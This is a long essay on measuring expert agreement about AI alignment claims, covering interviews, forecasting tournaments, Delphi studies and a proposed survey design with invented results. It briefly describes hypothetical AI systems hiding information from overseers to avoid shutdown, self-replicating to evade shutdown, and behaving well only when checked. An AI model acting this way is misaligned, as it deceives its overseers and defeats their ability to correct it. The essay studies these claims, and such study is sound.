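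Dawn Drescher pointed out that people interested in decision theory usually mean something sophisticated and very hard to build, while others mean an AI that acts roughly as a well-intentioned person would. Drescher thought the second kind might cause moral catastrophes. Drescher and Fernández therefore rejected the same statement for almost unrelated reasons.

The word "robust" caused similar trouble. Miles Tidmarsh, one of the organisers, explained that "robust alignment" was deliberately vague, so that voters could bring in their own views of how hard alignment is. But a voter who counts only a very demanding kind of alignment as robust may agree that robust alignment requires work during pretraining, while a voter with a lower standard may disagree, even if they agree on every fact about how training works.

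A third statement was that "partially aligned" AIs are likely to be stable under reflection. Brazilek and colleagues meant that an AI with most of our values would keep them after thinking about them. One voter asked what the statement meant, and another leaned towards agreeing because he thought the world would probably survive. Clarke said "partially aligned" had no meaning here, and Tidmarsh told him that complete disagreement was the right vote for his view. In CaML's second round, the voter Vakus Drake changed an answer "quite a lot" after reading an organiser's explanation.

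*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on podcast debates about AI risk, classifies disagreements as definitional, factual, causal or moral. Someone who asks what experts expect AI to do wants to know about facts and causes, but a vote count also reflects disagreements about definitions and morals.

### Ninety-seven conversations

An interviewer, unlike a pollster, can ask people what they mean. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers and chose 92 of them through papers submitted to two leading conferences. Gates reports in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* that each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and focused on arguments for worrying about advanced AI.

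Gates presented two arguments using an imaginary AI chief executive. In the first, someone tells the AI to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money, but nobody knows how to turn such wishes into something a system can optimise. In the second, the AI notices that its plans fail when people shut it down, so it leaves things out of the memo it sends to the people who approve its plans. Gates then asked what the researchers thought of each argument.

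| Argument | Answered | Called it valid at some point | Called it invalid at some point | Must have done both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent systems will not do exactly what their designers intended, and this is dangerous | 95 | 55 | 58 | At least 18 |
| Intelligent systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off, and this is dangerous | 91 | 55 | 51 | At least 15 |

The published analysis counts anyone who ever called an argument valid as accepting it, which gives 58 percent for the first argument and 60 percent for the second. If anyone who ever called an argument invalid were counted as rejecting it, acceptance would be at most 39 and 44 percent. Whether a majority accepts the arguments therefore depends on the counting rule. Many of the people who gave both answers were thinking aloud about an unfamiliar idea, so they weren't necessarily careless.

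Researchers who rejected the shutdown argument mostly gave one of two reasons. Some thought nobody would design an AI's objective in a way that created an incentive to avoid shutdown, and others expected people or other AI systems to keep the AI in check. The words "and this is dangerous" make the question double-barrelled. Someone who relies on oversight may well accept that the incentive will exist, but would have to answer "no", just like someone who thinks it will never arise.

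Only 41 percent of the researchers had heard of AI alignment. Of the 55 who called the first argument valid, 30 had not heard of it, so they were judging an idea that Gates had explained minutes earlier. An interviewer who presents an argument may change the opinion being measured, so these results are better evidence of how AI researchers respond to a sympathetic explanation than of what they believed before the interview. Gates could have measured both by asking for their opinions before presenting the argument.

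Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Forty-two of them (51 percent) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15 percent) said it had led them to do something new in their work. Gates did not ask in which direction their beliefs had moved. About 45 percent of those who had called the first argument valid reported a lasting effect, compared with 60 percent of the rest. Some of the doubters may have become more worried, while others may have found better objections. Respondents may also have overstated the effect because they were replying to their interviewer. Even so, with half of them reporting a lasting effect, the interview was not a neutral measurement of their beliefs.

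### Same prediction, different reasons

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) relied more on open questions in their interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven worked at the companies building the most advanced models and four had left such companies. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. Ten came through professional contacts and recommendations, and the interviewers asked participants to suggest people who disagreed with them.

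Twenty participants called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI systems first become very good at coding and later do research by themselves. But they worried about different things. In 18 interviews, people said automation would make every other AI risk worse, and in 17 they feared that society would not adapt in time. Six raised the concentration of power, and six the loss of jobs or human relevance.

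They also gave different reasons for expecting companies to keep their best research systems to themselves. Twelve mentioned protecting a lead over competitors, ten mentioned scarce computing power, and six mentioned security. These reasons determine what would change a person's mind. If computing power became plentiful, someone who expected secrecy because of scarcity should reconsider, but someone who expected it because of competition should not.

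The clearest split was between companies and universities. Company researchers mostly saw a straightforward path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles, such as coming up with truly original ideas. Company researchers attributed their confidence to having watched progress from the inside. One participant said an academic who raised such scenarios risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Others noted that academics who expect automated research tend to leave for the companies, and that companies have an incentive to impress investors. If any of these explanations is right, colleagues' opinions are not independent, so agreement among seven company researchers is weaker evidence than it looks.

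Participants also disagreed about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments when an AI system crosses them. One objection was that a precise limit, such as a test score, may have little to do with the danger, and a limit that describes the danger directly is hard to measure.

The counts from these interviews need careful interpretation. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies to reserve advanced systems increasingly for internal use. In the results, 10 of the 20 who clearly addressed the question expected this, six gave a mixed answer, and four expected public release. The number of people who mention an idea in an open conversation also doesn't measure how many would agree with it if asked. One person devised the categories for sorting the interviews, and the AI model Claude assigned people's positions on several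 questions. Field and colleagues say they make no definitive claims about a consensus.

*Big Picture AI Safety* reports 17 interviews with AI safety experts, a population closer to alignment researchers. But the interviewer asked about the field's overall strategy and avoided the details of technical concepts, so the interviews can't settle what alignment researchers mean by words such as "deceptive".

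### The persuasion tournament

Interviews bring out people's reasons but don't require them to defend those reasons against an informed opponent. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had experts and superforecasters debate each other for four months. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part, roughly half from each group, in four stages. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. A correct forecast of human extinction could never be rewarded, so for distant events the organisers scored participants on how well they predicted one another's forecasts.

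At the end of a forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's forecasts. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill should have led them to converge on good predictions.

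Karger and colleagues suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, especially about events too distant for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. They note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. This fits their explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that AI will be fairly safe until it becomes much more capable. The most worried participants also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts, another example of mistaken second-order beliefs.

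Short-term results haven't shown which side to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Experts had given a 21.4 percent probability to the results that language models achieved on MATH, a mathematics test, and superforecasters had given 9.3 percent, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The experts were closer, but predicting AI's mathematical ability is a different task from predicting whether AI will kill people.

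### Eight weeks on a single question

Alexander suggested that participants had spent too little time on AI because they were also forecasting many other risks. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It included 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and people in the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned expert spent 31.

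| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several severe harms from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

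The drop in the concerned group's forecast from 25 to 20 percent overstates the effect of the debate, because three of the six members who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the attention that politicians and the public had begun paying to AI risk after GPT-4. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain much of the gap between them.

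Much of the disagreement was about time. The groups agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century, but the sceptics expected it to take centuries longer to displace humanity. The definition of an existential catastrophe was also strict, requiring extinction or a collapse that would keep the population below a million or the world economy below a trillion dollars for a million years. A future in which AI ruled over billions of miserable people would not count. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a broader set of harms over a thousand years, the gap between the groups shrank from more than 150-fold to ten percentage points.

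The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts. In an illustration from the study, someone with a forecast of 25 percent identifies an event with a 20 percent chance of happening. She would lower her forecast to 6.2 percent if it happened and raise it to 29.7 percent if it didn't. The average of these, weighted by their chances, is 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25 percent, as consistent beliefs require. There is therefore an 80 percent chance that her forecast would change by less than five points.

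One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Sceptics said such a demonstration would worry them more than theoretical arguments did, and concerned participants would be reassured if years passed without one. Learning the answer should, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* points out that a small effect is not so surprising, because people would probably disagree less already if one question could settle a large disagreement.

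Other cruxes mattered mainly to one side. The concerned participants would learn most from progress in alignment research, and the sceptics from new lethal technologies or AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Both groups would also learn from whether their own peers changed their minds. That may be a sensible way to notice new evidence, but it makes members' opinions partly dependent on one another.

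### What stubborn disagreement shows

Severin Field had suspected that many sceptical AI researchers would change their minds if they knew the safety literature. The sceptics in this debate spent a median of 80 hours on the question, and their median forecast rose by 0.02 percentage points, so ignorance of the arguments was not the main reason for the disagreement. Most were professional-standard forecasters rather than AI researchers, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result should discourage anyone who expects agreement among alignment researchers to spread once outsiders hear the arguments.

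It is harder to say which side should change its view. One reader of the institute's summary argued that if a long argument fails to persuade clever people with a good forecasting record, it is probably not good enough. Another pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with history has to argue at length, while a sceptic can just observe that nothing like it has happened before. The sceptics' records deserve some weight, but those records come from questions that resolve within a few years, and superforecasters in the earlier tournament underestimated AI progress more than experts did.

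The size of the gap is also not evidence of how divided alignment researchers are, because the institute chose participants for their strong disagreement and had little use for people with views in between.

### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method, a form of anonymous debate, in the early 1950s. Its aim, according to Khodyakov in *Generating evidence using the Delphi method*, is to obtain a reliable expert consensus, often where there is no empirical evidence. Experts answer anonymously over several rounds, as in the 2026 study that ranked AI risks. Between rounds they see a summary of the answers, such as the median and the spread, sometimes with people's reasons, and can revise their own answers.

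The design is meant to avoid known faults of committees. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) lists several, including conformity and a tendency to discuss only what everyone already knows. Because answers are anonymous, a junior researcher can contradict a famous one without either knowing it. Participants don't have to agree in the end, as i2Insights (2026) stresses, because organisers can report the combined answers.

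In practice, though, many organisers hope the answers will converge. *The Delphi method*, from a forecasting textbook, treats the consensus as satisfactory once the spread of answers has narrowed enough, usually after two or three rounds. But the spread can narrow without anyone learning anything. If every expert moves halfway to the group's median after each round, a standard deviation of 20 points falls to 10 and then to 5, while the median does not change.

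Dropouts can also raise measured agreement without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 14 of 20 experts accept a claim and six reject it. If four of the six leave because they are tired of being outvoted, agreement rises from 70 to 88 percent.

Researchers have used questions with known answers to test whether convergence makes groups more accurate. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed such studies and found that in twelve of them, Delphi groups were more accurate than the simple average of people who had not interacted. They were less accurate in two studies and equally accurate in two. This suggests that people often learn from the feedback. But in a 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, students estimated facts such as crime figures over several rounds. Students who saw others' estimates moved closer together and became more confident, but the group as a whole did not become more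 accurate.

Feedback helps when people who don't know the answer can learn from people who do, but it can hurt when most people share a tempting mistake. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* (2016) states its finding on such questions in its title. The content of the feedback also matters. In one of Rowe and Wright's experiments, forecasters who saw others' reasons changed their answers less often than those who saw only numbers, but their changes were more likely to be improvements.

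Nobody can yet check answers about how future AI will behave, so a Delphi study of alignment claims could not easily distinguish learning from conformity. Moving towards colleagues' answers can be reasonable, as *Overcoming Expert Disagreement In A Delphi Process* (2015) discusses in connection with philosophers' debates about how to respond to an equally qualified person who disagrees. If one researcher puts the chance that AI will resist shutdown at 20 percent and an equally informed colleague puts it at 60, both might settle on 40. But they would have no more evidence than before, and someone who saw only the final answers would mistake a compromise for two matching judgments. Organisers should therefore publish the first-round answers beside the final ones and ask everyone who changed their answer why they did.

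## Designing and scoring a survey of alignment claims

The closest thing to a ready-made method for measuring agreement on a single claim comes from Peter Vickers, a philosopher of science at Durham University. He founded the Institute for Ascertaining Scientific Consensus, now called the Centre for Scientific Community Opinion Polling and Evaluation (C-SCOPE). It asks scientists about one statement at a time, and much of its method would work for alignment. A good claim to try it on is that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behavior from interpretability tools, because CaML's panel and its forum voters gave such different answers about it.

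### Ten-second polls

*Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion and extent of agreement*, by Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, describes the first large trial. In June 2023 they invited 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries to say how far they agreed that science had put it "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. Each scientist got a very short email, nearly always from someone at their own institution, with a link to the statement and a five-point agreement scale, and no other questions. The response rate was 33.9 percent, more than twice what AI Impacts achieved with a $50 payment.

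Of the 6,807 people who answered, 93.2 percent agreed. That seems low for such a safe claim, and the wording was partly responsible. At CONICET, Argentina's main public research institution, only 78 percent agreed. When the team asked scientists there again, this time whether scientific evidence "shows us" that a virus causes the disease, 142 of 143 agreed. The original phrase, "beyond reasonable doubt", apparently sounds awkward in Spanish. The invitation had also come from a philosopher, so some people may have thought the question was testing their philosophical subtlety.

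People who answered late agreed less. Agreement was 95.2 percent among the first 4,505 answers and works out to about 89 percent among the 2,302 people who answered later, mostly after a reminder. If people who never answered resemble those who answered late, the published figure is slightly too high.

Vickers's polls of astrobiologists are a better model for alignment, because that field is also small and also studies something nobody has yet observed.

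| Statement, shortened | Date | Answered | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life probably exists somewhere beyond Earth | February 2024 | 521 of 1,176 (44%) | 86.6% | 11.5% | Under 2% |
| Scientists have probably found life on the planet K2-18b | April 2025 | 496 of 1,270 (39%) | 6.6% | 28.0% | 65.3% |
| Scientists have probably found ancient life in a rock on Mars | September 2025 | 424 of 1,270 (33%) | 15.1% | 40.3% | 44.6% |

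In *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life*, Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues report that 88.4 percent of the scientists they polled outside the field in 2024 also agreed. The agreement within the field is therefore unlikely to come mainly from believers in alien life choosing to enter it, though outsiders were slightly more likely to disagree. An alignment survey could use machine learning researchers who don't work on safety as its comparison group.

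### Rewriting the claim

The claim about interpretability tools is too vague to use in a survey. "Deceptive AI systems" could mean current models that researchers have trained to lie, or a superintelligence. "Will be able to" doesn't specify a date or whether hiding successfully one time in a hundred would be enough. The claim also doesn't specify who is looking, or for how long. Two researchers could both believe that a superintelligence could fool anybody and that today's tools can catch today's models, yet one could agree with the claim and the other disagree because they are thinking of different systems.

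A better version fixes the system, the time and the conditions:

> Suppose that at the end of 2028 the most capable model at a leading AI company behaves well only when it expects to be checked. The company's interpretability team has full access to the model and one month to study it. Nobody has trained the model to evade the team's tools. The team would fail to discover the deception using only those tools.

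A separate note should define "discover" as picking out the deceptive model from ten similar ones, nine of which are honest, because a team that called every model deceptive would never miss one. The condition about training excludes a separate dispute over whether training a model against these tools teaches it to fool them. The organisers can ask about that in another statement.

The new version leaves out "probably", which the statements about alien life included. In *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life*, Vickers, Cowie and colleagues converted the 2025 answers into degrees of belief, counting "strongly disagree" as 5 percent and "strongly agree" as 95 percent. The averages were 28 percent for K2-18b and 41 percent for the Martian rock. But someone who sees a 20 percent chance of life on K2-18b could strongly disagree that scientists have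 *probably* found it, and the conversion would then count their belief as 5 percent. The team got similar averages with three other conversions, but those have the same problem.

Attaching probabilities to the answers themselves is safer. "Strongly disagree" could mean a chance below 10 percent that the claim is true, "disagree" 10 to 40 percent, "neutral" 40 to 60, "agree" 60 to 90, and "strongly agree" above 90.

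The rewritten statement is several times as long as the one about COVID-19, and some people will give up on it. But a short, ambiguous statement may be worse. Coda Story reports that one of Vickers's early questions, about the color of grass, set off a debate over whether grass has a color or only reflects light. Many people replied, but the data were nearly useless.

### The questionnaire

The first page should contain only the statement, so that the answer counts even if the respondent stops there. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, would read that the team "would fail to discover the deception", and the other half that it "would discover the deception". The organisers would then reverse the second group's answers and combine them with the first group's, which balances out people's tendency to agree with any statement.

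Below the five answers, the survey should offer two more, "don't know" and "the question is unclear". Without them, people who can't answer tend to choose "neutral". Vickers and his co-authors suggest that an astrobiologist might choose "neutral" either because they think the claim is about as likely as not or because they prefer not to speculate. Neutral answers rose from 28 percent for K2-18b to 40 percent for the Martian rock. Vickers and his co-authors think this reflects a real difference in opinion, because the two questions were equally speculative. They may be right, but they can't check this with only five answers.

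The second page would have four short questions:

- What is the main reason for your answer?
- What percentage of alignment researchers do you expect to choose each answer?
- How likely is it that a leading company will have such a deceptive model by the end of 2028?
- How well do you know interpretability research?

The question about likelihood is necessary because the statement covers only what would happen *if* such a model existed. The question about familiarity comes last so that people don't have to admit ignorance before giving an opinion.

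Before sending out the survey, the organisers should ask about ten researchers from different parts of the field to explain the statement in their own words. If three of them think "tools" includes reading the model's written reasoning, the statement needs another sentence to clarify the term.

### Where the field ends

Nobody knows how many alignment researchers there are. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the field had about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in other AI safety work, such as policy. It relied on guesses about what share of each organisation's staff worked on safety, and one commenter thought the total was probably much too low. One spring 2026 estimate was that AI safety research fellowships would turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people that year. The field could therefore have 600 members or a few thousand, depending on who is included.

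Vickers and colleagues built their list of astrobiologists from people who were main authors on articles in three journals over ten years and people who had presented at a large conference. A survey of alignment researchers would need more sources, because many of them don't publish in journals. The organisers could merge four lists: people who have written at least two alignment papers in the past two years, research staff at known organisations, recent fellows and their mentors, and people who regularly post technical work on the Alignment Forum. A screening question could then remove anyone who doesn't work mainly on alignment or the safety of advanced AI.

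The overlap between the lists gives a rough estimate of how many people are missing from both. Suppose 600 people are on the list of authors and 500 on the list of staff, with 300 on both. Half of the authors are on the staff list, so if the lists are independent, the staff list covers about half of the field, and the field has about 1,000 members. The two lists together contain 800 people, so about 200 are missing. The number missing is probably higher, because well-known people are likely to be on both lists, which makes the overlap too large.

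The table gives invented results for a survey of 1,500 people. "Agree" is the share who accepted that the team would fail, among those who chose one of the five answers on the scale. The last column shows agreement if the field is defined as that group and all the groups above it.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Chose an answer on the scale | Agree | Agree, running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
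| Interpretability researchers | 200 | 80 | 74 | 30% | 30% |
| Other experimental researchers | 400 | 140 | 122 | 44% | 39% |
| Theorists | 100 | 50 | 46 | 85% | 48% |
| Governance researchers | 300 | 90 | 64 | 59% | 50% |
| Recent fellows | 500 | 140 | 124 | 70% | 56% |

The organisers could report anything from 30 to 56 percent agreement from the same answers, depending on where they draw the boundary of the field. The psychologist John Cook, who led the climate paper count, argues in *Does a distant alien world harbor promising signs of life?* (2026) that sending a survey to too many kinds of scientists can undermine its results. Vickers replies that choosing too narrow a group of experts can bias the sample and miss minority opinions that later prevail. Both worries apply here, because interpretability researchers know the tools best but also have careers that depend on them. The organisers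 should therefore publish the whole table.

Survey designers also need to hear from each school of thought. In Bensinger's 2021 survey, researchers at MIRI gave far higher estimates of risk than everyone else, so the results would have looked much more optimistic without them. But a fixed quota for each school would make 100 theorists count as much as 500 fellows. It is better to invite everyone and weight each group by its share of the list. Weighting corrects for theorists answering more often than fellows, though in this example it only moves overall agreement from 56 to 57 percent. It also requires knowing which group everyone on the list belongs to, and people's schools of thought often aren't public, though their employers usually are.

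A small field can copy most of the method Vickers and colleagues used, including personal invitations, single-use links, and a warning email a week earlier to find dead addresses. But at an AI company, an invitation from a colleague may feel like one from the employer, so an outside body should send it. Protecting anonymity is also harder. Vickers and colleagues left out any combination of institution and discipline with fewer than ten scientists, but many alignment teams are smaller than that, so the organisers would have to publish results by type of employer rather than for each employer.

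Researchers in a small field also tire of surveys sooner. C-SCOPE's wider network covers about 50,000 researchers, according to Linköping University (2025), so C-SCOPE can ask different people each time. Astrobiologists have responded at lower rates since the first poll, though a third still took part in the fifth.

### Scoring the answers

These are the same invented answers from all 500 respondents, after reversing those from people who read that the team would succeed.

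| Answer | Score | People |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 1 | 30 |
| Disagree | 2 | 100 |
| Neutral | 3 | 60 |
| Agree | 4 | 160 |
| Strongly agree | 5 | 80 |
| Don't know | None | 45 |
| The question is unclear | None | 25 |

The 240 people who agree are 48 percent of all respondents, 56 percent of the 430 who chose an answer on the scale, and 65 percent of the 370 who took a side. Whether a majority agrees therefore depends on which respondents are counted. The most informative figure is 56 percent, because "neutral" now means that the respondent thinks the chances are about even. The report should still give the number of people who didn't know, a group that here includes about a quarter of the governance researchers.

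The wording also affected the answers. Of the people who read that the team would fail, 60 percent accepted the claim, compared with 51 percent of those who read that it would succeed. A survey that used only the "fail" version would have overstated agreement by about four points.

The mean score is 3.37, slightly on the side of agreement. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, is 1.22. The mean alone is a poor measure of how much experts agree with each other, because it would be 3 both if everyone were neutral and if half the field strongly agreed and half strongly disagreed.

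William Tastle and Mark Wierman designed an index to tell such cases apart. Tastle and Tastle (2006), in *Extending the Consensus Measure*, give the formula as

C = 1 + Σ pᵢ log₂(1 − |xᵢ − m| / d)

Here xᵢ is the score of answer i, from 1 to 5, and pᵢ is the share of people who chose it. The mean score is m, and d is the distance between the highest and lowest scores, which is 4. Σ means adding the terms for all five answers. Each term is zero for an answer at the mean and grows more negative the farther the answer is from it.

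If every respondent chooses neutral, every answer equals the mean. The logarithm term is log₂(1 − 0/4) = 0, so C = 1. If half the respondents choose each extreme, every answer is 2 points from the mean of 3. Each half contributes 0.5 × log₂(1 − 2/4) = −0.5, so C = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

In the invented survey, "agree" has a share of 160/430 = 0.372 and is 0.63 points from the mean, so it contributes 0.372 × log₂(1 − 0.63/4) = −0.09. The five terms add up to −0.48, which gives C = 0.52. If equal numbers of people had chosen each answer, C would be 0.43, so this field is only a little more united than one that is evenly split across the five answers.

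C is also 1 if everyone strongly disagrees, so a high score doesn't mean that people accept the claim. Tastle and Tastle offer a variant that measures distance from "strongly agree" instead of from the mean, so it falls to 0 if everyone strongly disagrees. The invented survey scores 0.64 on this variant. But the variant combines support for the claim with agreement among respondents, and in their example two groups of students with quite different answers both score 54 percent.

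The choice of index can reverse a finding. Vickers and his co-authors measured the spread of astrobiologists' answers with Shannon entropy, which is low when most people choose the same few answers. It was 1.85 for K2-18b and 1.91 for the Martian rock, so they reported more consensus about K2-18b. But Shannon entropy does not depend on the order of the answers, so a split between "agree" and "strongly agree" scores the same as a split between the two extremes. The Tastle and Wierman index shows trivially more consensus about the Martian rock, at 0.67 against 0.66 for K2-18b. Aeppli and Ruedin (2022), in *How to Measure Agreement, Consensus, and Polarization in Ordinal Data*, found that different measures can lead to substantively different conclusions. They recommend using several measures and looking at a graph of the answers.

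### Are there two camps?

None of these numbers shows whether a field has split into two camps. Koudenburg, Kiers and Kashima (2021) argue in *A New Opinion Polarization Index Developed by Integrating Expert Judgments* that two people on opposite sides of neutral relate differently from two people on the same side, even if both pairs' scores are equally far apart. Their index counts pairs of people and weights each kind of pair using the judgments of researchers who study polarization. A simpler version is the chance that two randomly chosen respondents take opposite sides. This is 2ab, where a is the share who agree and b the share who disagree, and it can't exceed 50 percent.

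| Pattern of answers | Agree | Mean | Standard deviation | C | Opposite pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone neutral | 0% | 3.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Half strongly disagree, half strongly agree | 50% | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 50% |
| Half disagree, half agree | 50% | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 50% |
| 58% neutral, 21% at each extreme | 21% | 3.00 | 1.30 | 0.58 | 9% |
| The invented survey | 56% | 3.37 | 1.22 | 0.52 | 34% |

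A field divided into mild supporters and mild opponents gets the same C as one where most people are neutral, but their pairs differ.

In the invented survey, a third of pairs of respondents take opposite sides. Fewer people are neutral (60) than disagree (100) or agree (160). If "neutral" and "disagree" were equally popular, chance would produce a gap this large between them in only about one in 500 surveys. This is fairly good evidence of two camps on this question.

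Differences between the averages of the five groups account for about 17 percent of the variance in the answers, so a split between interpretability researchers and theorists explains only a small part of the disagreement. The interpretability researchers are divided among themselves, with 44 who disagree, 22 who agree and 8 who are neutral. To find out whether the same people oppose each other on every claim, the organisers would have to ask about several claims and compare the answers, as Gordon and Dahl did with economists.

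The reasons people give may matter more than which camp they are in. Suppose that of the 240 people who think the team would fail, 150 say the tools will still explain too little of what happens inside large models, 60 say the model will learn to disguise its internal activity, and 30 give another reason. Only the 60 expect what most readers would understand by an AI *hiding* from interpretability tools. They are 14 percent of the people who chose an answer on the scale, and a headline saying that most researchers expect AI to hide from these tools would badly misrepresent the other 180.

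### When to use the word "consensus"

Nobody should call the invented result a consensus, since 56 percent agree and 30 percent disagree. Closer cases need a rule, and the percentage who agree is a poor one on its own. Vickers and his co-authors point out that if 86.6 percent agree, the other 13.4 percent could be neutral or strongly opposed. They call the existence of alien life a consensus view partly because under 2 percent of astrobiologists disagreed.

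An alignment survey could reasonably report expert agreement on a claim when at least 80 percent of the people who choose an answer on the scale agree, no more than 10 percent disagree, and a majority agrees in every large group of respondents. The last condition would prevent 500 recent fellows from outvoting the specialists.

Vickers prefers a baseline from an earlier poll to a fixed threshold. If only 93 percent of scientists will agree in a short poll that a virus causes COVID-19, it makes no sense to demand 97 percent on a harder question asked the same way, so 93 percent becomes the baseline for later polls. The organisers of an alignment survey could set a baseline by including a statement that hardly any researcher doubts, such as that some AI models have given false answers to their users. If 92 percent agree with that, then 85 percent on the claim about interpretability would be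 close to the highest agreement anyone could expect.

Before collecting any answers, the organisers should publish the rule they choose, the exact wording, the boundary of the field and how they will treat neutral answers. Otherwise they could report whichever of 48, 56 and 65 percent they liked best. In July 2024, Vickers's team registered its plan for surveys about announcements of alien life, nine months before the announcement about K2-18b. Organisers can still depart from a registered plan, but readers can see what changed. The team had also registered a plan for its first trial, but later changed the statement, the number of institutions and the software, and it listed those changes when it published the results.

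Even a clear consensus may not deserve much confidence. Vickers and his co-authors concluded that 86.6 percent agreement justified only moderate confidence in alien life, because the evidence is indirect. Evidence about the models of 2028 is also indirect, since nobody has studied them, so 90 percent agreement about them would mostly show that researchers reason alike.

### Asking again

The organisers plan to repeat the two 2025 astrobiology polls after three years. That would be far too slow for AI, where a year seems the longest sensible gap. Repeating the survey also makes the date in the statement a problem. If the next survey still asks about the end of 2028, respondents will be imagining new tools over a shorter period, and their answers may change for that reason alone. Asking about the end of 2029 instead would change the question. Survey organisers could give each version to half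 of the respondents.

A change of less than about six points between two surveys of this size could be due to chance. Knowing whether individuals had changed their minds would help, but Vickers's team deletes the links between people and votes, so it can only compare totals. An outside body could instead keep a private code for each respondent, though this would make the survey somewhat less anonymous.

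The most serious objection to such a survey is that publishing the results may create pressure to conform. A doctoral student who reads that 85 percent of the field accepts a claim may decide not to write a paper against it, and a funder may decline to pay for one. But majorities are sometimes wrong. Vickers et al. mention that from the 1930s to the 1950s, geologists in the United States, Britain and Australia tended to dismiss continental drift, while South African geologists were more open to it. A worldwide poll in 1940 might have discouraged some of the South Africans from arguing for it.

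But the same poll, broken down by country, would also have shown American geologists that a whole community of colleagues took the idea seriously. Publishing results can correct pluralistic ignorance. If alignment researchers expected 75 percent of their colleagues to accept the claim about interpretability, and the survey found 56 percent, publishing the result would make it easier to disagree. The pressure to agree is most likely to do harm when the majority is large, so the organisers should then print the dissenters' reasons as prominently as the percentage.

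The organisers can also measure how seeing the previous result affects answers by showing it to a random half of the respondents before they answer the second survey. With about 215 people in each half, a difference of up to about nine points could be chance, so the organisers would reliably detect only a large effect.
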